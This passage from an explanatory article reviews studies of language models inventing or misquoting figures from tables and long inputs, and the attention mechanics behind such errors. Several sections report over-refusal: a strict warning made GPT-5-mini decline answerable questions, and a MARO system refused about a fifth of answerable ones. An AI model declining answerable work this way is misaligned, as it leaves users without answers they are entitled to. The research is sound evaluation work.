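A model that gives a sales figure for Elm, a shop that isn't in the table, has invented the figure, which is a different error from leaving a few rows out of a total. The most direct measurements of fabrication at different input lengths come from two studies by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

### Writing the answers before the documents

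*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced a benchmark called RIKER. RIKER starts with the answers and generates documents from them, whereas test builders usually start with documents and work out the answers. A program fills a relational database (a set of linked tables) with made-up people, companies, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. No language model writes any of the text, and the database serves as the answer key.

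Suppose the database holds these two leases:

| Landlord | Tenant | Monthly rent | Pet deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Lets | Mara Quill | $2,150 | (no pet clause) |
| Harbour Lets | Owen Pike | $1,980 | $300 |

The program writes a lease for each row, and the model sees only the leases. "What is Owen Pike's monthly rent?" is an ordinary question. The probes for fabrication come in two kinds:

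- "What is Tobias Fenn's monthly rent?" asks about someone who appears nowhere. The program takes such names from the unused part of the list that supplied the real tenants, so they look plausible. The right answer is "Unknown", and any figure is an invention.
- "What pet deposit did Mara Quill pay?" asks for a detail that her lease lacks. The right answer is "N/A".

The fabrication rate covers both kinds of probe but no ordinary questions, so misquoting Owen Pike's rent doesn't count towards it.

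### Fabrication rates up to 200,000 tokens

Roig's second study, from March 2026, is much larger. It covers 35 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The models processed about 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

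These are some of the fabrication rates, in percent, each at the temperature that gave the lowest rate:

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
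| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers in the study, 1.19%. The published percentages fit 126 probes at 32K, so this is about 12 invented answers out of 1,008. The median model invented an answer to roughly a quarter of the probes, and the worst, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, to 78%. Model size predicts this rate poorly, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than both the 8-billion and the 405-billion versions.

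Up to 128K, the choice of model affects how often answers are invented more than the input length does. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32K and 128K, 19 invented more at the longer length and 7 invented less, with a median change of about 4 points. The phrase "nearly tripling at 128K" in Roig's summary refers to the lowest fabrication rate in the study, which rose by only two points.

The rise is clearer at 200K. All eleven models tested at that length invented answers more often than at 32K, by a median of about 10 points. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had the same rate at 32K, so tests on short inputs alone would not have shown a difference between them. At 200K, Qwen3 Next's rate was only 3 points higher, while GLM 4.6 invented answers to more than two-thirds of the probes.

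No model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200K, but this result is weaker than it sounds because most of the eleven models tested at that length were not among the best at resisting fabrication even at shorter lengths. Seven models were below 10% at 32K, and only two of them, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, were tested at 200K. Roig left out models that didn't natively support 200K, including GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at 128K.

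Three of the models that invented fewer answers at 128K than at 32K (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small) were poor at answering ordinary questions, so their rates may have fallen simply because they replied "Unknown" more often.

Roig calls length the strongest driver of increased fabrication, but the number of similar documents grows with length. In the first study, the 32K input had 10 leases among 110 documents, while the 200K input had 60 leases among 637. A model asked for Tobias Fenn's rent therefore had six times as many other rents it could wrongly give. The questions also differed between lengths. Padding the ten leases with unrelated text and asking the same questions would show how much of the rise is due to length.

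### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

At 32K tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts that the documents contained, scoring 91.5% and 90.2%. But on questions about things the documents did not contain, GLM 4.5 Air invented answers 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5% of the time.

To find Owen Pike's rent, a model needs to match a name and copy the number beside it. For Tobias Fenn, it has to recognize that no name matches and decline to answer, even though the question is worded as if he has a lease and the input is full of rents. A model that always gives the best match it can find will do well on the first task and badly on the second. Roig suggests that the makers of the GLM and MiniMax models trained them specifically to resist fabrication, but the study includes no direct evidence about their training.

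The abilities are related, however. Every model that found less than 70% of the facts also invented answers to about 40% or more of the probes. Being good at finding facts seems necessary for a low fabrication rate at 32K, but it isn't enough.

### Does temperature zero cause more invention?

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. Roig argues that this setting, which many people use for factual work because it removes randomness, can increase fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48, and temperature zero did so in 42.

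This comparison understates how well a temperature of zero did, because it sets zero against three higher temperatures combined (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would be best about a quarter of the time, so zero would be best 22 or 23 times. It was best 42 times. Zero therefore appears to be the best single setting for avoiding fabrication, though only slightly, since the differences between settings were often small.

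Roig's argument against temperature zero is much stronger for endless repetition. With long inputs, models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit their output limit, and they can't escape the loop if they always choose the most probable token. Llama 3.1 8B did this at 128K in 14% of answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%.

Reducing endless answers doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In the first study, raising GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200K cut the number of endless answers from 184 to 4, but accuracy also fell from 37% to 27%.

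### Three different rates for one model

The two studies' results for Qwen3 Next differ widely. In the first, its fabrication rate fell from 40.9% at 32K to 9.6% at 128K, then rose to 15.2% at 200K. In the second, it rose from 7.0% to 8.0% to 10.3%.

The 40.9% figure comes from very few questions. The first study's 32K test had 110 questions, of which only about 11 were probes, so the figure corresponds to 36 inventions in 88 answers. Roig blames the small number of probes and also reports a bigger test, with four sets of 150 probes each. The text gives this test's input length as 128K, but the list of experiments gives 32K. The 32K figure is correct, because the token counts work out to about 27,500 input tokens per question.

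That gives three fabrication rates at 32K for the same models:

| Model | First study, 11 probes | First study, 600 probes | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9 | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 38.8 | 49.5 |

More probes don't fully resolve the disagreement. Qwen3 Next's rate stayed between 18.0% and 21.7% across the four larger sets but was 7.0% in the second study. Temperature probably explains little of this difference. The second study reports each model's rate at its best temperature, while the first used 0.4 throughout, but DeepSeek V3.1's rate moved only from 6.4% to 8.4% across the four temperatures on one type of server.

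The software that runs the model may matter more. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 14.4% on another type of server, and Roig suspects that an older version of that software was the cause. So a rate of 7% could easily be 15% or 20% in another setting, and the difference between 7.0% and 10.3% for Qwen3 Next is too small to be strong evidence about the effect of length.

GLM 4.6's collapse at 200K is more convincing because it appears in both studies, at 78.6% and 69.5%. In both, GLM 4.5 also rarely invents answers, while Llama 3.1 70B often does. The trend across models between 32K and 128K is less consistent. In the first study, 13 models got worse and 11 got better.

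### Telling a model not to make things up

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to admit when the answer isn't there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested this instruction on four models, using text from Honoré de Balzac's novels with made-up facts inserted. They varied the text's length from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum input and asked 30 questions each time. Some answers were stated in the text, some had to be inferred, and some weren't there.

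Both versions of the prompt asked for the most logical answer that followed from the text. The stricter version added that the model should answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up." These are the percentages of correct answers without and with the warning, averaged over all lengths:

| Model | Stated facts | Inferred facts | Absent facts |
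|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

The warning barely helped Gemini and Claude. It helped DeepSeek a little, with almost no downside. It helped GPT-5-mini most, but the model also began to answer that facts were missing when the text contained them, especially in long inputs. At GPT-5-mini's full length of 272,000 tokens, the warning raised its score on absent facts from 73% to 90% but lowered its score on stated facts from 89% to 72%.

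Most real questions have answers, so the 17-point loss affects more questions than the 17-point gain. If 10 in every 100 questions have no answer, the warning prevents about 1.7 invented answers but also about 15 correct ones. It would then be worth using only if one invented answer does more harm than nine missing ones, which may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a shop's monthly sales.

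Length by itself had little effect on fabrication here. Without the warning, the four models scored 0.5 to 5 points lower on absent facts at full length than their average across all lengths. For Gemini, full length means a million tokens.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through full-length inputs in nine different patterns. GPT-5-mini found all ten stated facts when they lay mostly near the beginning and end, but none when they clustered tightly around the middle. With the warning, it also found none in two other patterns. In all three patterns, it scored 100% on absent facts, probably because it refused to answer anything.

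They report a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that chance alone would produce a gap between ten right answers and none. That calculation treats the ten questions as independent, but the model answered all 30 in one response, and a single decision to refuse everything would produce all the zeros. Repeated runs are needed to tell how often this happens.

*MARO* (2026), which tests question-answering systems on Korean policy reports, found a similar trade-off. One system refused all 10 unanswerable questions in each run but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never gave a plain refusal, but usually said the information was missing and then offered something related, much like saying that Tobias Fenn isn't in the documents but that a similar tenant pays $1,980. Scoring these responses as refusals makes the second system look careful, while scoring them as answers makes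 it look as if it invents information.

### Closed models in 2026

Roig tested only open models from 2025 or earlier, not closed ones such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports newer figures by input length for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. The inputs describe up to 8,779 made-up star systems, guilds and creatures in four formats, one of which gives each entry its own small table. They range from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, but only Sonnet and Gemini received inputs longer than 128,000.

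Eliav asked 5,760 questions about facts that the text never stated. The models invented no answers at any input length or in any format.

Frequent refusals could explain some of the zeros, but not those up to 64,000 tokens, where all five models answered at least 98% of ordinary questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet still answered between 67% and 87% of them correctly, depending on the format. When Eliav asked the models to confirm a false figure, such as the wrong width for a star, they increasingly declined to answer instead of correcting it. Haiku's refusals rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000, and Sonnet's from 15% to 79% at 512,000.

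A better explanation is that Eliav's probes were easy. Every entry of a given kind has the same set of attributes, so a fact missing from one star system is presumably missing from all of them, and the model has no value from another system to copy. In Roig's test, all the other leases give a rent, which the model could copy.

Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench*, used harder probes, published by the analyst firm AIMultiple in August 2026. Each one makes a claim about a figure that a company's earnings call never mentioned, such as its carbon emissions, and the model has to answer "not mentioned". Other documents in the input often give similar figures for other companies. These are the error rates on 204 claims:

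| Model | Input tokens | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 250,000 | 66.7% |

Claude Fable 5 made no mistakes, but it searched the documents with tools instead of reading them all in its context window.

Gemini 3.5 Flash never invented an answer in Eliav's test but got a third of Dilmegani's trap questions wrong. Part of the gap may come from Dilmegani's scoring, which counts "no" as a fabrication. A model that rejects a claim about 8,700 tonnes of emissions hasn't necessarily made anything up, since the company didn't report that figure. Dilmegani also tested each model at only one length, so the results can't show whether errors rise as the input grows. Still, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered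 nearly all the trap questions correctly with a million tokens of input, a far better result than any of Roig's models achieved at 200,000, though on a different task.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly declined 95% of unanswerable legal questions when the surrounding passages were random, but passages on a related topic misled them more easily. A question about Elm in a ledger of 3,000 shops is closer to the related-topic case, because every row contains a sales figure that would look like a plausible answer.

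## Misquoting and skipping table values in written answers

Models also get values wrong that are plainly in the table. A benchmark that marks only the final answer misses many of these errors, so Yang and colleagues checked everything a model wrote on the way to its answer. They give an example of each kind of data referencing error:

- In a table of awards, a model made an incorrect citation by taking "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" for the name of an award, although it came from the "Organization" column. The award was "Best Supporting Actress".
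- A model made an omission when it set out to list every row of a table and skipped the row for "Oct 23".

Models don't always catch their errors when they check their work. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed the rows one by one but left out the sixteenth, so it counted 16 first places instead of 17. It recounted three times, twice renumbering the rows from zero, and left out the same row each time. Yang and colleagues observe that after a first error, a model often relies more on its own text than on the table.

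### A judge with the answer key

Reading thousands of long responses by hand would have taken too long, so the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge. Claude received the table, the question and one segment of the response at a time. For reasoning models, the team split the response wherever the model wrote a word such as "Wait".

The judge also received the correct answer, because without it the response sometimes misled the judge. When asked which country had won the most silver medals, one model mistook the Soviet Union's 7 golds for silvers and named it instead of Sweden, which had the most silvers with 4. The judge accepted this response at first, but caught the error once it had the correct answer.

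Three annotators then reviewed the judge's verdicts on 100 segments and found 92.67% of them correct on average. That agreement is good, but the low error rates are still uncertain. The judge had found errors in half of the set from which the segments were drawn, whereas it passes most real responses. If 7% of the passed responses contained an error, a measured error rate of 5.7% would mean a true rate of about 12%.

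A different judge might also give different results. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models turned short lists of facts into sentences, and two judge models scored the same sentences for accuracy from 1 to 5. The penalty for counterfactual input was 0.18 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge and 0.05 with Kimi K3, whose scores agreed better with those of human annotators.

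### How often models misquote

These are the results on WikiTableQuestions, in percent:

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with an error | Flawed responses with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4 | 5.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 14.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 16.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8 | 35.5 | 33.0 |
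| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5 | 46.0 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7 | 46.5 | 30.7 |

None of these is a leading model of 2026, and the leading ones probably misquote less.

Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's flawed responses still reach the right answer, often because the error doesn't change the result. In a true-or-false question about a table of scores, the model misquoted 0.714 as 0.704, but both numbers are lower than 0.763, the score it was comparing against. Based on the published percentages, about 8.5% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers come with a misquoted or missing value in the working. Someone who copies figures from the working could therefore copy a wrong one even when the answer is right.

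Flawed responses are still much less reliable. Qwen3-8B answers correctly in 47% of them, compared with about 82% of the others. The errors may not cause the whole gap, because hard questions presumably lead to both more misquotes and more wrong reasoning. The judge may also be more likely to flag errors when it can see that the final answer is wrong.

Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions. The training raised accuracy from 43.3% to 76.1%, but the share of responses with at least one referencing error also rose slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that referencing data is a separate skill that this training doesn't improve. Another possibility is that the trained model quotes more values from the table, which gives each response more chances to contain an error. An error rate per quoted value would help to settle the question.

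Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Kochelka and colleagues found that an instruction to treat the supplied facts as authoritative helped even less, leaving 88% of the scores unchanged. Some of the misquotes they found corrected errors in the data. For example, when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year.

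### Filtering and resampling

If the judge can spot these errors, it can also act as a critic that rejects flawed responses. Yang and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- With filtering, the model answers each question eight times, and the critic keeps the responses with the fewest errors. The final answer can then come from a majority vote among them.
- With resampling, the critic checks each segment as the model writes it. If it finds an error, the model writes that segment again, with a limit of eight tries, before moving on.

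Filtering works only if some responses to a question are better than others, which is often the case. For 1,509 of the 4,344 WikiTableQuestions questions, Qwen3-8B produced at least one response with errors and at least one without. On those questions, filtering raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4%. On the full set, it raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 56.2% to 62.9% for Llama 4 Scout.

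All of these gains come from the judge that sees the correct answer. It can't be used in practice, since anyone who already has the answer doesn't need the model. Yang and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit. They also trained a small critic, Critic-4B, that works without the answer. The next table shows accuracy on the full test sets with resampling:

| Model and test | No critic | Judge that sees the answer | Critic-4B |
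|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 77.1 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 77.5 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 49.5 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.8 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 46.9 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 55.7 | 61.9 | 58.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, TableBench | 54.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
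| Llama 4 Scout, FinQA | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

The gain of "up to 12.0%" in the paper's summary is the increase from 54.8 to 66.7 for a weak model in a setup that used the answer key. Part of that gain may have little to do with misquotes. The judge is instructed to ignore other mistakes, but if it checks wrong answers more carefully than right ones, it will tend to reject wrong answers.

The gains available in practice are Critic-4B's, which range from 0.3 to 6.9 points. They are about a point or less for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models. On WikiTableQuestions, the error rate fell from 14.0% to 10.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.0% to 30.6% for Distill-Qwen-7B.

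The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained first on the Claude judge's verdicts and then with reinforcement learning. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound segments, its F1 for spotting errors is 78.2, up from 69.5 before training. A critic that flagged every segment would score 66.7, so the untrained model was barely useful.

It would also raise many false alarms on ordinary text. Suppose it catches 78% of errors and wrongly flags 22% of correct segments. If 14% of segments contain an error, only about 37% of the segments it flags actually contain one. A false alarm leads to an extra attempt but usually does little other harm.

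Majority voting is a simpler remedy that needs no critic. On the questions with a mix of flawed and sound responses, a majority vote over eight responses raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by about 6 points, while resampling with Critic-4B raised it by 2.5. Voting gave the larger gain in all nine combinations of model and test, but it requires eight complete responses, whereas resampling rewrites only what the critic rejects.

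Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, give another reason for modest expectations. They trained models to grade each step of an answer about a table, then chose the answer with the highest average grade. When a 7-billion-parameter grader could run code to check cells and sums, its accuracy in grading individual steps rose from 81% to 91% on WikiTableQuestions. However, higher average grades didn't reliably mean more correct answers. An answer can contain many correct but irrelevant steps, or a wrong step that doesn't affect the result. On two datasets it wasn't trained on, the grader did slightly worse than a majority vote (53% against 56%, and 60% against 62%).

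### Errors on short tables

The tables in these tests are mostly short. WikiTableQuestions tables average 843 tokens and TableBench tables average 513, according to *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026). A model can therefore misquote a table without a long input, even when the table takes up less than 1% of its context window.

It also means the rates can't show whether misquoting gets worse with length. Yang and colleagues give no breakdown by table size in the main text or the appendix. Their method might not work on long tables anyway, because the judge also has to read the table and could make the same kinds of errors as the model it is checking.

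The closest indirect evidence comes from Wang, Gan and Qi, who had three models answer questions using whole tables. Average accuracy was 76.3% on tables of up to 2,048 tokens and 63.9% on tables of more than 6,144. On questions that needed a count, sum or similar summary, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 44.9%. Many of the longer tables probably come from a different dataset, so length may not be the only cause.

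They also sorted wrong answers by main cause, 200 from tables under 4,000 tokens and 200 from longer tables that still fit in the context window. Failure to find the right evidence was the main cause of 17% of the errors on the shorter tables and 26% on the longer ones. Since wrong answers are also more common on longer tables, such failures would rise from roughly 4% of all answers to 9%. This estimate is rough because the two analyses divide the tables at different lengths and some of the sorted answers came from methods that shorten the table first.

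Reading more carefully may also help less on longer tables. *ROT* (2025) has a model work through the table row by row, which is meant to keep its attention on the data and reduce hallucinations. Wang, Gan and Qi tried this with GPT-5-mini and got 81.7% accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 76.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On 336 questions about longer tables, which averaged 3,819 tokens, the two methods scored 56.5% and 55.9%, a difference of two questions.

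Even the effect of adding a few facts is uncertain, because the measured effect can depend on which model judges the answers. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy score fell from 4.95 with one fact to 4.66 with four to nine facts when DeepSeek was the judge, but stayed at about 4.95 when Kimi was.

### Basketball games in three formats

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, used much longer inputs and had a person check the output for errors. Two open models from 2024 summarized 30 professional basketball games from a record of every play, more than 450 per game. Each model received each game in three formats: the raw log, a table with one row per play, and JSON. The raw log, which they call unstructured, describes each play in a phrase such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The other two formats separate the player, action,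 distance and score.

| Format | Input tokens | Errors per 100 words, Llama-3.1-70B | Errors per 100 words, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

One of the researchers marked 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries, or about 18 per summary. Compared with the raw log, JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen, even though it made the input more than five times as long. Any harm from the extra length was evidently smaller than the benefit of the clearer structure.

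Every format covers the same games, but the information differs slightly. The raw log gives only players' initials and surnames, and Qwen sometimes filled in the names of people who weren't on either team. The researchers also adapted the prompt to each format. The table and JSON versions are a fairer comparison because both come from the same separated fields. JSON still has 32% fewer errors than the table for Llama and 27% fewer for Qwen, even though it is more than twice as long.

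Some errors in the count are not misquotes. One summary credited LeBron James and Anthony Davis with 63 points between them when the correct total was 77, which could be an arithmetic mistake. The count also includes opinions such as "pivotal moment". A second annotator checked nine summaries and agreed on 96% of the number errors but only 31% of the opinions, so the count is more reliable for numbers than for opinions.

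JSON may help because it repeats the column names in every row. On the short tables of WikiTableQuestions, Yang and colleagues found errors in 17.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses with CSV and 14.0% with JSON. But the rate was almost as low with Markdown (14.3%), which doesn't repeat the names. Repetition might matter more in a basketball game's table, where the header can be 450 rows away.

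## What happens inside the model when a table is long

A model could make errors when a header is 450 rows above its cell. Thousands of other tokens may draw attention away from the header, or the model may have rarely seen such distances in training. It may also find the header and the row but connect them wrongly.

Some researchers test explanations for a model's errors by changing one thing inside the model and checking whether its answers change. Others only record the model's internal activity and look for patterns that accompany errors. Recordings are weaker evidence of what causes an error, because a hard question could produce both the pattern and the error.

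### More tokens, less weight

Attention weights start as scores, one for each token. A function called softmax turns them into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose one token out of n holds the answer. It scores s + Δ, and the other n − 1 tokens all score s. Its weight is

e^(s + Δ) / (e^(s + Δ) + (n − 1) × e^s) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

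The s cancels out, so only the lead Δ and the number of tokens matter. A lead of 5 gives e^5, or about 148, which is plenty in a short input and very little in a long one:

| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 13.8 |

Rearranging the formula gives the lead that keeps the weight at a fixed level w:

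Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

The lead therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the same requirement holds when several tokens are relevant. It also shows that the requirement goes away with an alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

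In a real table, some of the other tokens score higher than the rest. If 100 of the 999 others trail the right token by only 2 instead of 5, the right token's weight drops from 12.9% to 4.9%. Adding about 1,900 unrelated tokens would lower it by the same amount. Other shops' sales figures could therefore dilute attention much more than the same amount of filler, which fits the finding that dense text is harder for models than sparse text of the same length.

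*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution must happen eventually. If the attention scores for n tokens all lie within a range of δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A model with a finite vocabulary can't produce scores outside some fixed range, so each of its attention heads (the separate attention mechanisms within a layer) must spread its weight thinly over a long enough input. The paper also describes a small network with one head, trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at that size, but the weight spread out as the number of items repeatedly doubled.

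"Long enough" may mean very long, though. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the range of scores averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, close to the lead of 5 in the example, but the widest ranges were 14.8 and 32.7, respectively. A head with a lead of 14.8 could still put over 70% of its weight on a single token among a million. A model needs only a few such heads to find a cell, so the average head may not indicate what the model can do.

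A token with a small weight can still have a large influence. A layer adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to their weights, and the model then rescales the result to a standard size. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that this rescaling can make dilution harmless if the number of competing values stays fixed. For example, a token with 1% of the weight can determine the result if the other 99% contributes almost nothing. But in a ledger, thousands of other figures contribute too, and rescaling also enlarges their contributions.

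### Sharpening attention

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and give the code number of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

The table shows how much of the attention output in layer 19 came from the right document. The model settles on the first digit of its answer in this layer. The accuracy figures are for web-search queries from the MS MARCO dataset. The last column is for a conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately.

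| Documents | Share of output from the right document | Language model, % correct | Search model, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91% | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 19% | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 6% | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 20.2 |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36%, so material from the wrong documents had replaced material from the right one. Distance can't explain this, because the researchers restarted the position numbers for each document.

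Dilution can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, however. The search model has no shared attention to dilute, and its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, presumably because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. At 10,000 documents, the language model scored only 20 points below the search model, which leaves only that gap for dilution to explain. The gap is much larger on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on Wikipedia, where the search model still got 79.5% right with 10,000 documents and the language model got 0.5%.

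The correct document's own score also fell as the collection grew. Since the model processes each document separately, the change must have come from the query, which had already picked up information from other documents in earlier layers. The formula for a single head doesn't account for this accumulation across layers.

Gollapudi and colleagues tested whether dilution caused the low accuracy by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, a correction based on the formula. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 56.8% on HotpotQA and from 0.2% to 16.5% on MS MARCO. Restricting the later layers to the 256 highest-scoring documents gave even higher accuracy, 78.5% on HotpotQA and 18.8% on MS MARCO.

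Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, got a similar result without retraining. They trained models with 345 million parameters on inputs of 8K tokens and tested them on longer ones. They measured how widely the attention weights spread by their average entropy. In a model with ordinary attention to every token, it rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K. These values are equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 85 tokens at 8K and nearly 1,200 at 64K.

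For a token at position p beyond 8,192, the team then multiplied every score by

1 + 0.1 × ln(p / 8,192)

At 64K this makes the scores only 21% larger, but it had a dramatic effect on accuracy:

| Task | 8K | 64K | 64K, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden fact | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Find one among similar facts | 99 | 0 | 83 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 54 | 0 | 21 |

This is strong evidence that dilution caused most of the failures to find a fact, because the text and the trained weights stayed the same. Performance on following a chain of variables recovered much less, so a task with several steps evidently needs more than sharp attention.

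Another of their models failed even though its attention stayed concentrated. It uses Native Sparse Attention, which selects a fixed number of text blocks for each token to read closely. Its attention entropy changed by only 0.3 between 8K and 64K, yet its accuracy at finding one fact fell from 89% at 8K to 25% at 32K. The model was selecting the wrong blocks. It ranked the block containing the fact first in at least one layer in 29% of cases at 8K and 10% at 64K.

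Both teams tested small models at many times their training length, so these results may exaggerate the problem for commercial models trained on long inputs. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the MS MARCO test still fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. But the search model's score fell almost as much, so similar documents could account for most of Gemini's drop without any dilution.

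### Distances that are rare in training

Attention also requires information about token positions, since "Birch, 421" and "421, Birch" contain the same tokens. Many open models, including Llama and Qwen, provide this information through rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, their positions affect the score only through the difference between their angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

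Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position by rotating parts of its query and key vectors at different speeds. The fast rotations help to tell neighbouring tokens apart, while some slow ones don't complete a full turn within the training length. On a longer input, these slow rotations reach angles that didn't occur in training. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a RoPE model trained at a length of 8K tokens found the hidden fact every time at that length and never at 16K.

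Long distances are unfamiliar even within the training length, because they occur so rarely. In a text of L tokens, the number of pairs that are i tokens apart is

f(i) = L − i

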